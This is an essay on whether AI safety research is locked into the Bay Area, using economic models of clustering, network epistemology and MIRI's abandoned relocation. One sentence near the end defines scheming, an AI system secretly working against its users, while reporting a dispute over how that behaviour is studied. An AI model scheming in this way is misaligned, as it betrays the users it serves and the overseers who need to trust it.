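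## How a research field becomes locked in to one region

Kenney and von Burg attributed Silicon Valley's lead to path dependence, the idea that early events can decide an outcome long afterwards. A related idea is lock-in, in which a group stays where it is because no member gains by leaving alone, even if all would gain by moving together.

*Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railway gauges (the distance between the rails). Railway companies save money when their trains can run on one another's track, so new lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another. No company then had much reason to change its gauge unless its neighbours did too.

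People who call a field locked in to a region often run together three claims:

1. Early accidents decided where the field settled.
2. The field stays there even after the original reasons for settling have gone.
3. Staying is wasteful, because the people in the field could do better somewhere else.

The claims that a field settled in a region by accident, that it is stuck there, and that the region suits it poorly each need separate evidence. A field can settle somewhere by accident and later leave, or stay for decades in a place that suits it well.

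### Arthur's model of location

The economist Brian Arthur showed how accidents could decide where an industry settles. As Arthur recounts in *Increasing Returns*, Marshall had speculated that if several competing firms all benefited from growing, the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start". But economists could not work out which firm that would be. Arthur's solution was to treat the growth of a market as a series of random events, and his *'Silicon Valley' locational clusters* (1990) applies this to regions. The model works like this:

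1. Firms enter an industry one at a time, in random order.
2. Each firm compares the regions. The value of a region to a firm is q + g(n), where q is how well the region itself suits that firm and g(n) is the pull of the n firms already there.
3. The firm settles in the region with the highest total and never moves.
4. That region now has n + 1 firms, so it attracts the next firm a little more strongly.

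Firms differ in q because, for example, one needs cheap land and another needs a port. The only random element is the order in which firms arrive.

Suppose researchers, instead of firms, are choosing between two cities, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and living in the preferred city is worth 10 points to each researcher. Every researcher already in a city adds 2 points to its value.

Early newcomers go where they prefer, so the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running tally of coin tosses. One city is certain to get six researchers ahead eventually, which takes 36 arrivals on average. If A gets six ahead after 36 arrivals, it has 21 researchers and B has 15. A six-researcher lead makes A's pull 12 points stronger, which outweighs a 10-point preference for B, so every later newcomer chooses A and adds to its lead.

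Even someone who knew everything about both cities could not have predicted the winner. But the cities' own merits still matter. If 60% of newcomers preferred A, rather than 50%, A would win about 92% of the time.

The outcome changes if the pull levels off. Suppose a city stops getting more attractive once it has five researchers, because nobody has time to talk to more than that. The pull never exceeds 10 points, so it never outweighs anyone's preference, and each city ends up with about half the researchers. If the pull stops growing at ten researchers, the result depends on the order of arrival. Every later newcomer chooses the city that gets six researchers ahead while the other has four or fewer, which happens about 24% of the time. Otherwise both cities reach five, and after that neither city's pull can outweigh a newcomer's preference for the other.

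Arthur proved the general result that if a region's attraction to firms grows without limit as more firms locate there, one region eventually dominates the industry with probability one. He also showed that if this attraction has a limit, some orders of arrival still lead to a single dominant region, while others leave several regions sharing the industry as they would if firms did not attract one another.

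Lock-in also requires a city's pull to grow fast enough as it gains researchers, and the productivity estimates suggest that it may not. If the elasticity of productivity with respect to cluster size is constant, a city with 2,000 researchers has the same proportional advantage over one with 1,000 as a city with 20 has over one with 10. A city's pull keeps growing as it adds researchers, but its advantage over another city doesn't widen if both grow at the same rate.

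Wiebe's corrected elasticity of 0.0588 is probably too small for higher productivity alone to gather a field into one region. If the elasticity is causal and researchers' preferences vary evenly from strongly favouring one city to strongly favouring the other, two cities of equal size would tend to stay equal as long as the researchers with the strongest preferences would give up more than about 12% of their output to live where they prefer. Many people give up more than that to live near their parents. So if AI safety is gathering in the Bay Area, other things, such as jobs, funders and friends, must largely explain it.

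Arthur's model also assumes that everyone can choose any region. Researchers who can't get an American visa can't choose the Bay Area, so other hubs will keep some newcomers even if the Bay Area's concentration of researchers makes it much more attractive.

### Towns that outlived their purpose

The best evidence that a location can outlast its original advantage comes from American river towns. Before the railways, boats carried most goods over long distances. Where rapids or falls blocked a river, traders had to unload their goods and carry them overland (portage). Towns grew up at these points because they were natural places to buy and sell. Richmond, Virginia, for example, stands at the falls of the James River, where growers from further inland brought their tobacco to meet ocean-going ships. Canals and railways made the stop unnecessary during the nineteenth century.

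Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied what happened to such places afterwards. In the south-eastern United States, rivers drop from the hills to the coastal plain along a line that runs for hundreds of miles. They treated every point where a river crosses this line as a portage site, whether or not they knew of an early trading post there, because records are more likely to survive for towns that did well. They compared land within 15 miles of these points with other land in the same river basins.

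In 2000, counties near a portage site were about two and a half times as densely populated as comparable counties. (Bleakley and Lin describe their estimates as increases of 50% to 110%, but these are differences in logs, so the actual increases are larger.) Towns on rivers that drain more land are also bigger, as one would expect if they grew by handling goods that came downstream. A 10% larger river basin is associated with about 4% higher population density.

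Portage sites did not shrink when their advantage disappeared. Their lead over nearby places was about 58% larger in the second half of the twentieth century than between 1790 and 1870, when traders still used many of the portages. Most of the extra growth came before about 1930. Since then, the portage towns have grown at about the same rate as other equally dense places.

Bleakley and Lin found little sign that the towns survived just because it would have been a waste to leave so many buildings. Little of today's housing dates from before portage became obsolete, and the share is even smaller near portage sites than elsewhere. Housing there is no cheaper or more plentiful than in other places of similar density. They could not rule out that some other, unmeasured durable asset kept people there, but they think it more likely that people want to live near other people and don't much mind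 where, and the old towns gave them an obvious place to gather. *History and the Sizes of Cities* (2015), a follow-up paper, also concludes that history determines which of several possible long-run patterns emerges, and that the slow decay of old buildings does not fully explain its effect.

This is good evidence that places persist, but weaker evidence that industries do. A region can keep its people while losing a particular field. Richmond is still a city, although no one there works in portage anymore, and Boston stayed rich by moving from computers to biotechnology. Lancashire's cotton towns, by contrast, declined along with the cotton trade. AI safety research might stay in the Bay Area only as long as the AI industry does.

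Natural advantages may also explain why cities persist. Bleakley and Lin mention research on Japanese cities that the Allies bombed in the Second World War, which quickly returned to their earlier growth paths. If accidents alone had decided where those cities were, the damage should have moved some of the population for good. Bleakley and Lin suggest that natural advantages may vary more among Japanese sites than among sites in the American South and Midwest. If so, history would have the most influence where the possible sites are about equally good.

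### Whether staying is wasteful

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, argued that economists were too quick to assume that a persistent outcome is a wasteful one. They used video recorders to illustrate the difference. VHS beat its rival Beta, and because people wanted to swap tapes and rent films, whichever format got ahead was likely to stay ahead.

If the two formats were equally good, it did no harm that VHS won by luck. If Beta later turned out to be better but nobody could have known this at the time, consumers might regret the choice, but they made no avoidable mistake. The outcome was wasteful only if there was a feasible way to do better. For example, most buyers might have preferred Beta and chosen VHS only because they did not know that others felt the same. Or switching today might be worth more than it costs, and yet nobody switches. (Liebowitz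 and Margolis don't think that Beta was in fact better.)

In the two-city example, suppose the first six newcomers all happened to prefer A, so that A now has 100 researchers and B has none. This wastes nothing, because B would have been just as good for the group. Then rents in A rise until each researcher pays 30 points more than in B. A researcher who moves to B alone saves 30 points but loses 99 colleagues worth 198 points in total, so nobody leaves. If all 100 moved together, they would keep their colleagues and pay less rent.

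Whether they should move depends on the cost of moving. The group would gain if moving cost 10 points each but lose if it cost 40, in which case staying in A would be the right decision even though everyone complains about the rent. Liebowitz and Margolis also count the cost of organizing a move. If getting 100 people to agree takes more effort than the move is worth, moving isn't a better alternative.

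Their argument can become circular, because someone who takes every failure to move as proof that moving was too expensive will never find any waste. But they allow for cases where people know of a better arrangement and could reach it, and they are right that a critic has to describe one. For AI safety, a critic would need more evidence than high rents in Berkeley. The critic would have to name another region, show that researchers would do better work there, and explain how enough of them could move there at a reasonable cost.

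### How AI safety came to the Bay Area

The Bay Area had advantages as a location for AI safety research. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, started in Atlanta in 2000 and moved to Silicon Valley a few years later. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that later helped set up the largest funder of AI safety, started in New York and moved to San Francisco. Both moves brought the organizations closer to donors in the technology industry. The region's universities and technology companies might well have attracted safety researchers even if MIRI had stayed in Atlanta.

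Chance had more influence on the field's exact location. According to *Location Discussion Takeaways*, Habryka moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality were there, and Vaniver, whose friendship helped restart LessWrong, probably moved for the same reason. Each arrival gave later ones another reason to come, as in Arthur's model. If MIRI had settled in San Jose, the field's shared offices might now be there instead of in Berkeley.

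### MIRI's search for a new home

MIRI's attempt to leave Berkeley in 2020 and 2021 is the best-documented test of whether the field could move elsewhere. After the pandemic forced its staff to work in new ways, MIRI began to consider whether Berkeley was still the best place to be. In late 2020 its main candidates were the Toronto area and a part of rural New Hampshire within a couple of hours' drive of Boston.

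*Location Discussion Takeaways*, written in a personal capacity by someone who worked for MIRI, considers how a move would affect the wider rationalist community. It estimates that at least 400 members lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. The author counted about 38 shared houses in Berkeley and San Francisco and assumed that each had five people and that half of the community lived in such houses, which gives 380. The true number was probably higher, since the community had sold nearly 300 tickets to a single winter event.

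Most of these people cannot have been AI safety researchers, since McAleese estimated that the whole field had only about 400 full-time equivalents worldwide in 2022. But the non-researchers were the researchers' friends, partners and housemates, and they made it harder for the researchers to leave.

The author and some housemates then went through all the rationalists they knew and could think of five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. This was a guess about other people's plans by someone who opposed the idea, and the destination was unusually remote. Boston would surely have attracted more. The author argued that any new location would have to make it easy for others to follow MIRI, with jobs outside MIRI, a supply of young people to befriend, date and hire, and an international airport within about two hours' drive. The author doubted Toronto because many Americans would have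 trouble getting visas.

In May 2021 MIRI announced that it would probably move. *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* explains that MIRI wanted a quiet campus, ideally of 50 acres or more, where researchers could go for walks and think clearly, but close enough to a city for restaurants and company. After hundreds of hours of searching, MIRI had narrowed its list to 30 promising areas and found two suitable properties. One was near Bellingham, a town of 90,000 between Seattle and Vancouver, where homes cost about 40% as much per square foot as in Berkeley. The other was near Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, a little over an hour by train from New York. MIRI was also interested in southern New Hampshire, the Austin area and Reno, but had not found a campus there.

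MIRI then decided to stay unless it found a new reason to move. An update to the post attributes this mainly to uncertainty about strategy. MIRI had changed its research plans in late 2020 and did not want to make an expensive move based on a guess about what it would be like in two or five years. It also planned to let more staff work away from Berkeley. MIRI had also come to think that Bellingham was too isolated and too dark in winter, and that the area around Peekskill had too much Lyme disease.

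### Whether it was lock-in

MIRI's main stated reason for staying in Berkeley was uncertainty about what it would be doing in five years. That would be a good reason for any organization to put off buying a campus, even if it had no neighbours, whereas lock-in would mean that MIRI stayed because it needed to be near its neighbours. Concerns about Lyme disease and dark winters have nothing to do with lock-in either. The worry about isolation in Bellingham does, at least in part, since MIRI wanted to be able to see friends and colleagues, but the update mentions it only as a secondary reason.

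MIRI had also come close to leaving without the rest of the field. The May post gave even odds on a campus near a small town or an ordinary office in a city like Reno, and barely discussed staying. MIRI apparently thought that the benefits of a quiet place outweighed the loss of its neighbours. That loss would have been easier to bear for MIRI than for a researcher who leaves alone, partly because its staff would have moved together.

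Losing neighbours may have mattered more to MIRI than the update suggests, since organizations don't always give all their reasons. In a comment on the May post, a reader who worked for a large funder warned that the remote locations would seriously damage hiring, especially of people whose partners also needed jobs. But the public record does not support the claim that lock-in kept MIRI in the Bay Area.

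Waiting turned out to be sensible. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would now prioritize communicating the dangers of AI to policymakers and the public. A campus in the woods, chosen to help mathematicians think, would have been poorly suited to that work.

*Location Discussion Takeaways* gives a much clearer example of lock-in. Its author probably dislikes the Bay Area more than the average community member does, and would probably move everybody to Oxford if a magic wand could do it. Yet the post recommends that the community and MIRI stay, because the author thought keeping the community together was more important. The author would rather move with everyone than stay, but would rather stay than move alone, which is what lock-in means. One person's preference can't show that the whole community was locked in. Others liked the Bay Area, and those who wanted to leave disagreed about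 where to go.

### Agreements to move together

If people stay only because they can't move alone, they could sign an agreement that takes effect once enough people have signed. In the two-city example with a 10-point penalty for moving, even a researcher who prefers A does better by going to B once 48 of the other 99 are certain to go. An agreement that took effect at 60 signatures would therefore be safe to sign, because nobody would have to move if it fell short, and the other 40 would want to follow if it succeeded.

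The best-known real attempt at a coordinated move is the Free State Project, which asked libertarians to promise to move to the same small state once 20,000 had signed. They chose New Hampshire in 2003 and reached 20,000 signatures in 2016. Five years later, only a minority of the signers had moved. Signing was free and nobody could enforce the promise, so the signatures overstated how many people would come.

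The rationalist community doesn't seem to have tried a formal agreement. One reader of *Location Discussion Takeaways* offered to join a group move to Boston, but nobody appears to have collected such offers into a list with a threshold for moving. The first difficulty would have been choosing a destination, whereas everyone in the two-city example agrees that B is the alternative. The post's author made a spreadsheet of nearly 1,500 cells listing candidate places and what people wanted from them. Some people wanted high salaries and others wanted low rents, which rarely occur together.

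Researchers can make short moves without all agreeing to move together, because someone who moves an hour away can still see everyone, and others can follow one at a time. The author thought that MIRI or a sizable group could move to the South Bay, around San Jose, without disrupting the community much. A cluster could move a long way in short steps like this, but only if there are suitable places to stop on the way, and there are none between Berkeley and London.

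### Moves by a large employer or funder

Large employers often strengthen existing clusters instead of starting new ones because, as Marshall said of employers in general, they go where the skilled workers are. They do this even though they can bring their own cluster with them and so have less need to wait for others. Kerr and Robert-Nicoud (2020) note in *Tech Clusters* that 238 cities competed for Amazon's second headquarters, which shows how much local governments will do to attract a large employer. In 2018 Amazon chose New York and the Washington area, which both already had plenty of skilled workers, though it dropped New York a few months later after local opposition.

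In AI safety, the frontier labs are the only private employers in the Bay Area big enough to take much of the field with them if they moved. MIRI was too small, if it is true that only five people outside it would have followed. Governments may have a better chance of drawing researchers elsewhere, because they have their own reasons to hire in their capitals, as Britain did in London.

A funder can also pay people to move to a region. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder became a major donor to AI safety, moved to the Bahamas in 2021 and paid for people in the effective altruism movement to work there for a few months. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, before a lasting hub had formed. People who move for one funder's money have little reason to stay when it runs out, unless enough other employers have arrived.

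### Shocks

A shock can break lock-in by removing the benefits of the old location for everyone at once. When the pandemic closed offices in 2020, a researcher in Berkeley lost most of the contact that made the rent worth paying, and could leave without giving up much. Some people did move away, and MIRI began its search that year. But people expected offices to reopen, and most expected their colleagues to come back to the Bay Area, which gave them a reason to return too.

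Longer shocks can have permanent effects. Before the Second World War, Germany's main airport was in Berlin. After the country was divided, Frankfurt took over, and it kept its position when Germany reunited in 1990. Bleakley and Lin cite this as a case where history determined a location. Airlines, like researchers, gain from sharing a hub, and the four decades of division were long enough for them to build what they needed in Frankfurt. A few months of closed offices was too short a time to build a new hub for AI safety.

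### Where newcomers go

In Arthur's model nobody moves, so a region gains or loses its lead only through the choices of newcomers, who have no local colleagues to leave behind. This makes lock-in weaker in a fast-growing field, because the people who have already settled soon become a minority. AI safety nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025 on McAleese's figures, so another region could have overtaken the Bay Area in those years without persuading any researcher to leave it. London has grown partly by hiring newcomers. A new hub needs to offer them jobs when they are choosing where to start, which is much easier than organizing a group move for people who already have homes and friends in Berkeley.

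## Whether concentration makes researchers think alike

A field can get stuck with its ideas as well as its location. The standard example is the Ruhr in western Germany, which grew rich on coal and steel and declined with them from the late 1950s. Grabher (1993), in *The weakness of strong ties*, blamed part of the decline on the close ties among the region's companies. Firms that made mining and steelmaking equipment had served the same few customers for decades and learned what they wanted through personal contacts, so they spent little on marketing or their own research and had few other customers when orders fell. Managers who mostly talked to one another also agreed that the fall in demand was an ordinary downturn, when it was permanent. Companies, unions and regional politicians worked together to protect coal and steel instead of developing something new.

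The Ruhr had the long-standing contacts that economists expect to make a cluster productive, and Grabher thought those contacts kept people from seeing that the slump would last. But it is hard to tell how many people were mistaken, because owners with money tied up in mines and furnaces had good reason to call the slump temporary, whatever they privately thought.

The worry about AI safety research has a similar form:

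1. People who meet often come to share assumptions.
2. Shared assumptions narrow the range of approaches that a field tries.
3. A narrow range is costly when nobody knows which approach will work.
4. So a field that gathers in one place is more likely to miss the approach that works.

*There should be more AI safety hubs* briefly warns that too much concentration can lead to groupthink and leave new ideas unexplored.

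### Whether contact produces agreement

Researchers in one city may agree because they influence one another, or because people who already agreed moved there, which is another case of sorting. If the same blog posts convinced Berkeley's researchers before they arrived, sending half of them to Denver would produce two groups with the same views. Nobody seems to have recorded what researchers believed before and after they moved.

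People can reach a false consensus even when each of them reasons well. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of research on how beliefs spread, illustrates this with a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles, then announces a guess after hearing all the earlier guesses. Suppose the first person draws two reds and a blue and says "red", and the second draws two blues and a red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds and may have drawn three, so the second person also does best to say "red". The same reasoning applies to everyone after them who draws two blues and a red. If eight more people all draw two blues and a red, all ten will say "red", although together they have drawn 19 blue marbles and 11 red ones.

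In laboratory versions of this game, groups waste information in roughly this way. Some players trust their own marbles more than they should, which helps later players.

A researcher who sees three respected colleagues switch to interpretability, without hearing why, knows their choices but not the evidence behind them. Living nearby may help, because she can ask them over lunch what changed their minds. Someone who follows the field from a distance sees more of the announcements and less of the reasoning. Contact can also widen the range of work, as it did in Paris when asbestos removal put laboratories side by side. So people who meet often probably don't always come to think alike.

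### Zollman's model

The players in the marble game would avoid their mistake if they showed one another their marbles. But sharing evidence can also mislead a group when its members decide what evidence to collect. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) shows how, using a model that two economists, Bala and Goyal, had designed:

1. Scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse.
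2. Each scientist starts with a random belief, between 0 and 1, about how likely the new method is to be better. Those above 0.5 use the new method and the rest use the old one.
3. Each scientist sees their own results and those of the people they are connected to, and revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
4. They repeat this until everyone has given up the new method or everyone is almost certain that it is better.

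Only work on the new method reveals anything about it. Once everyone has given it up, no further result can bring them back.

In Zollman's own example, four medical researchers, A to D, start with probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better. C and D try it because their probabilities are above 0.5. The treatment is in fact better, but both get a disappointing result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two thirds. D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. Her own result lowers them to 1.29, a probability of 0.56, so she would carry on. If she also hears C's result, her odds drop to 0.86, a probability of 0.46, and she gives up.

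| Researcher | Starting belief | After everyone shares results | If C and D do not hear each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When all four share their results, nobody uses the better treatment again. The chance of two disappointing results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If C and D do not see each other's results, D continues alone. Suppose her next three results are good, and each multiplies the odds in favor of the new treatment by 1.5. B sees these results, raises his probability that the new treatment is better to 0.59, and starts using it too. C can see B's results, so C also starts to get new evidence.

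Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten scientists, running each case 10,000 times. Scientists arranged in a ring, who each saw only two neighbours' results, found the better method more often than scientists who saw everyone's results, but took much longer. Among all possible networks of six people, four of the five most reliable would have split if any one link were removed. These results apply when the new method is better. If it is worse, every group eventually drops it, and more links make this happen sooner.

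### When the effect disappears

In Zollman's simulations, the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with other values and found that the ring's advantage depends on the two methods being this close. With ten scientists who each make 1,000 trials a round, the advantage is under two percentage points if the new method works 51% of the time, and it disappears at 52.5%.

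Larger groups also gain less from limiting contact. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, a ring always found the better method, while a fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group, and few researchers would wait a hundred times as long to avoid an error rate of less than 1%.

Zollman's effect still holds for small groups with small samples and methods that are hard to tell apart. Parts of AI safety are like this, since a line of research may have a dozen people and noisy tests. But the scientists in Zollman's model can see whether a treatment worked, while safety researchers often want to know whether a method would control systems more capable than any they can test. Changing how widely they share results will not give them that information.

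Even where the effect is real, keeping researchers apart is a clumsy remedy because, as Rosenstock and colleagues point out, it deprives them of data exactly when data are scarce. A group can also keep pursuing a promising method if some members are stubborn, or if the group requires more evidence before dropping any method. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a related model in which scientists sometimes try the option that looks worse. The ring does better than the fully connected group when scientists do this 5% of the time, but worse when they do it 35% of the time.

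Few people will volunteer to explore an unpopular approach, because the explorer will probably fail while everyone else benefits from the information. Zollman describes exploration as a public good for this reason. A funder could pay a few people in Berkeley to keep working on an approach their neighbours have abandoned, without asking anyone to move.

### Connections on Broadway

Uzzi and Spiro (2005), in *Collaboration and Creativity*, looked for a similar effect in data on Broadway musicals that opened between 1945 and 1989. They linked artists who had worked on the same show and calculated a number, Q, for each year's network. Q is high when an artist's collaborators have often worked with one another and short chains of acquaintances connect any two people in the industry. In 1947, clustering was about 4.15 times what chance would produce and the chains were 1.37 times as long, so Q,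 the ratio of the two, was about 3. By 1987, Q had fallen to 1.33.

Musicals were most likely to make money and please the critics when Q, a measure of how closely connected the network of their creators was, fell in the middle of its range. Uzzi and Spiro suggest that some connection lets good ideas pass between teams and makes unfamiliar ones easier to trust, but that too much leads every team to draw on the same material.

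Business writers often retell this as advice to build teams from a mix of old partners and strangers. In Slate's *Six Degrees of Innovation* (2012), the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected that Q describes the whole industry, not any one team. The regressions support him, because the share of a team's members who had worked together before made no measurable difference to a show's success. The study is therefore relevant to how closely a whole field should be connected, but not to who should share an office.

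But the evidence that Broadway was ever too closely connected is thin. The coefficients that Uzzi and Spiro report imply that the best value of Q was about 2.4 for profits and 2.3 for reviews. Q was above 2.4 only from 1945 to 1950. The evidence that too much connection hurt profits therefore comes from six seasons and 86 new shows, all just after the war, and anything else unusual about Broadway in those years could have produced the same result. In the rest of the data, which cover nearly four decades, Q was below 2.4 and more connection went with more success.

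### After a star dies

A better-designed study concerns the life sciences. Researchers had already used the deaths of star scientists to measure how much their collaborators lost, and the same deaths can be used to study what everyone else does afterward. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined the small subfields in which 452 eminent scientists were active when they died. They defined each subfield by finding papers on the same topics as the star's recent work, then compared it with similar subfields whose star was still alive.

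After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the star published more, by 8.6% on average in Azoulay and colleagues' working paper. Many of the newcomers came from other fields and cited different literature, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. So nobody had been pursuing some good approaches to these topics while the star was alive.

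Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge stars. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered subfields that relied on a narrow set of techniques or whose members collaborated closely, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

The study of star scientists by Azoulay and colleagues is the best support for the claim that a close group can narrow what a field tries. But these groups are close in topic and collaboration, and a star's collaborators could live anywhere. A senior safety researcher in Berkeley who thinks little of an approach may discourage a student in London as easily as one across the street. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and AI safety has far fewer people than the life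 sciences and a much shorter history.

### When a narrow range is costly

Suppose that exactly one of two approaches works, each is equally likely to be right, and a field has 100 researchers. If they all choose the same approach, they have a 50% chance of success. If they split evenly, they are certain to succeed if 50 people are enough to make an approach work, but certain to fail if it takes 80. A narrow range of approaches therefore hurts a field only when a smaller group can still make progress.

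Variety may also be worth having because circumstances change. Writing about Eastern Europe after communism, Grabher and Stark (1997) argued that reorganizing an economy along a single pattern may help it adapt in the short run, but that losing other kinds of organization makes it harder to adapt later. Similarly, if companies changed how they build AI systems in a way that made one family of safety methods useless, a field that had put nearly everyone on that family would have to start again.

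### Whether British researchers think differently

The two largest groups of safety researchers, in the Bay Area and Britain, would give the field some protection if they disagreed. *There should be more AI safety hubs* claims, without examples or data, that they already have "distinct identities and priorities" and that the resulting debate improves the work in both places.

*Reflections on EA & EAG following EAG London (2024)*, an attendee's impressions of an effective altruism conference, similarly suggests that people there did not share the beliefs of "Bay-Area EA" and that many thought AI safety important but not overwhelmingly so. The writer admits that the people they spoke to were far from a random sample. The disagreement with the Bay Area was also about how much AI safety matters compared with other causes, so it is weak evidence of which research methods these people would favour.

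British and Bay Area organizations work on somewhat different things. For example, the UK AI Security Institute mainly tests models for the government, while Redwood Research in Berkeley concentrates on control. But the institute would test models wherever the government put it, and a difference in what employers need done doesn't show that researchers in the two places hold different beliefs.

Some of the best-known disagreements don't divide researchers by location. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute warned that studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its users, could repeat the mistakes of 1970s ape-language research. They thought that a small, close community was too ready to see what it expected. The disagreement was not simply between London and Berkeley, because Apollo Research, one of the best-known groups that study scheming, is in London,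 like the institute.

The dispute over mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts, offers equally mixed evidence. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and blamed the leaders of Anthropic and like-minded funders. Hendrycks's organization and Anthropic are both in San Francisco. Google DeepMind, in London, has pulled back from some of its own work in the field.

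### How to test the claim

The simplest test would be to sort papers and blog posts from London and Berkeley by topic and see how much the two lists differ. It would have to compare similar employers, such as nonprofits with nonprofits rather than with a frontier lab. Even then, there are so few employers that one, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could determine the result.

Citations would show whether researchers in each place mostly read local work. As in the patent studies with narrow controls, the test would be whether London papers cite London work more often than Berkeley papers on the same specific topic do. But researchers also cite work to attack it, so citations would be better evidence of who reads whom than of who agrees.

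A more direct test would be to survey researchers on the probability that each of ten approaches will turn out to be useful. Suppose that answers about one approach average 60% in the Bay Area and 40% in London, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points within each place. With equal numbers of researchers in each place, location would explain only 100/(100 + 625), or about 14%, of the variance in answers, so most of the disagreement the field needs would already exist within each place.

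Surveying the same people again after a year would help to separate influence from sorting. MATS, a research training programme that runs in both Berkeley and London, could survey its participants before they start and after they finish. If the Berkeley and London groups begin with similar views and end with different ones, the places or the mentors probably changed them. If the groups already differ when they arrive, much of the difference is due to sorting.

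### Forums and funders

Researchers in London and the Bay Area probably differ little in how they think. Transformer treats the two places as one community, whose members read the same forum, LessWrong, and often apply to the same donors. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with the arrival of very powerful AI. The training programmes MATS and ARENA, through which many newcomers enter the field, depend on the same few donors.

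In Zollman's model, all that matters is who sees whose results, so researchers on opposite sides of the Atlantic are still linked if they read the same posts. A shared funder may have an even stronger effect, because applicants in both cities will propose projects they expect it to like. Researchers at a second office with the same funder and reading list could easily end up thinking like those at the first.

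Teams often share doubts about their own methods only in person, though, not on forums, so researchers in each city could keep their own opinion of which methods are failing. London also has some funding of its own, since the British government and Google pay most of the staff at its largest technical organizations. If researchers in London do have a separate view, the reason may be who pays their salaries more than their distance from Berkeley. A donor who paid for a London office and filled it with people who would otherwise have worked in Berkeley should not expect them to develop a similarly separate view.

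Researchers could also find disagreement nearby. Transformer reports complaints from academics who study language processing that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore their conferences and reinvent their methods. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me," which a researcher could say in any city. Many people who write safety papers have no known tie to a specialist organization. They are the field's nearest equivalent to the outsiders who arrived after a star's death, and some of them work at the university in Berkeley.

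## Diminishing returns and the case for a second hub

Opening a second office is a poor way to get independent views. A better reason to open one would be that the Bay Area can no longer make good use of the people who move there.

### When a hub is too big

Suppose a hub has ten senior researchers, each of whom can train four juniors well. The first forty juniors all get good training. The forty-first has to join a mentor who already has four, so she still adds to the hub's output, but less than the fortieth did. Economists call this diminishing returns.

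Congestion costs can rise even while each researcher stays as productive as before. If employers have to raise salaries by 10% to outbid one another for staff, the same grants pay for fewer researchers.

A hub can have diminishing returns and high congestion costs without being too big, because whether it is too big depends on what its researchers could do elsewhere. If the forty-first junior researcher would have no mentor in Denver, getting half of a mentor's time in Berkeley is better. A hub is too big only if the field would get more done on the same budget with some of the hub's researchers elsewhere.

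As the field grows in the Bay Area, it causes congestion by making mentors' time and desks in shared offices scarcer and by raising the pay of experienced staff. It has little effect on rents, which people usually cite as evidence that the area is too crowded. More than seven million people live in the region, so another three hundred safety researchers would not noticeably raise anyone's rent. High rents are a reason to hire elsewhere however small the local cluster is.

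### Why people might overshoot

*The Sizes and Types of Cities* (Henderson, 1974) makes the best-known argument that cities grow too large. As a city grows, the net gain from living there first rises, while agglomeration economies outweigh congestion, and then falls, when congestion outweighs them. The 1972 working paper behind the article places the economy on a flat, featureless plain, so no site is naturally better.

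Albouy, Behrens and colleagues (2016), in *The Optimal Distribution of Population across Cities*, set out the standard version of the argument before disputing it. It is easier to follow with some invented numbers. Suppose each researcher in a city of n researchers gets a net benefit of

60 − (n − 200)²/1000

points. Someone who works there alone gets about 20 points, and the benefit peaks at 60 points when there are 200 researchers. Suppose also that anyone can get 50 points by working somewhere else. People will then keep arriving until the city offers only 50 points, which happens when it has 300 researchers.

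The city grows too large because newcomers consider only what they will get. When it has about 300 researchers, each of them loses 0.2 points if one more arrives. Their total loss of 60 points is more than the 50 the newcomer gets. Albouy and colleagues note that the economist Frank Knight used similar reasoning in 1924 to explain why free roads become too crowded.

A city of 100 would also offer 50 points, but it would not stay at 100, because each arrival would make it more attractive to the next person. Cities therefore tend to settle at sizes where extra people make them worse.

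Suppose there are 600 researchers in two such cities of 300. Each gets 50 points, but would get 60 if they were split among three cities of 200. The first person to move to an empty third city would get only about 20. If 100 people moved together, 50 from each city, they would still get 50 points, while those who stayed would get 57.5 because their cities were less crowded. Everyone would therefore rather that somebody else moved. This is another case of lock-in, and it is why the standard argument predicts both too few cities and cities that are too large.

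Someone who can create a whole city at once could solve the problem. *Political economy of city sizes and formation* (Henderson and Becker, 2000) contrasts a theory in which people gather without anyone organizing them with one in which large land developers compete to build cities. A developer who offered homes to 200 people at once could charge them for part of the benefit. The nearest thing to such a developer in AI safety is a government or a very large funder.

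### Reasons to doubt that large cities are too large

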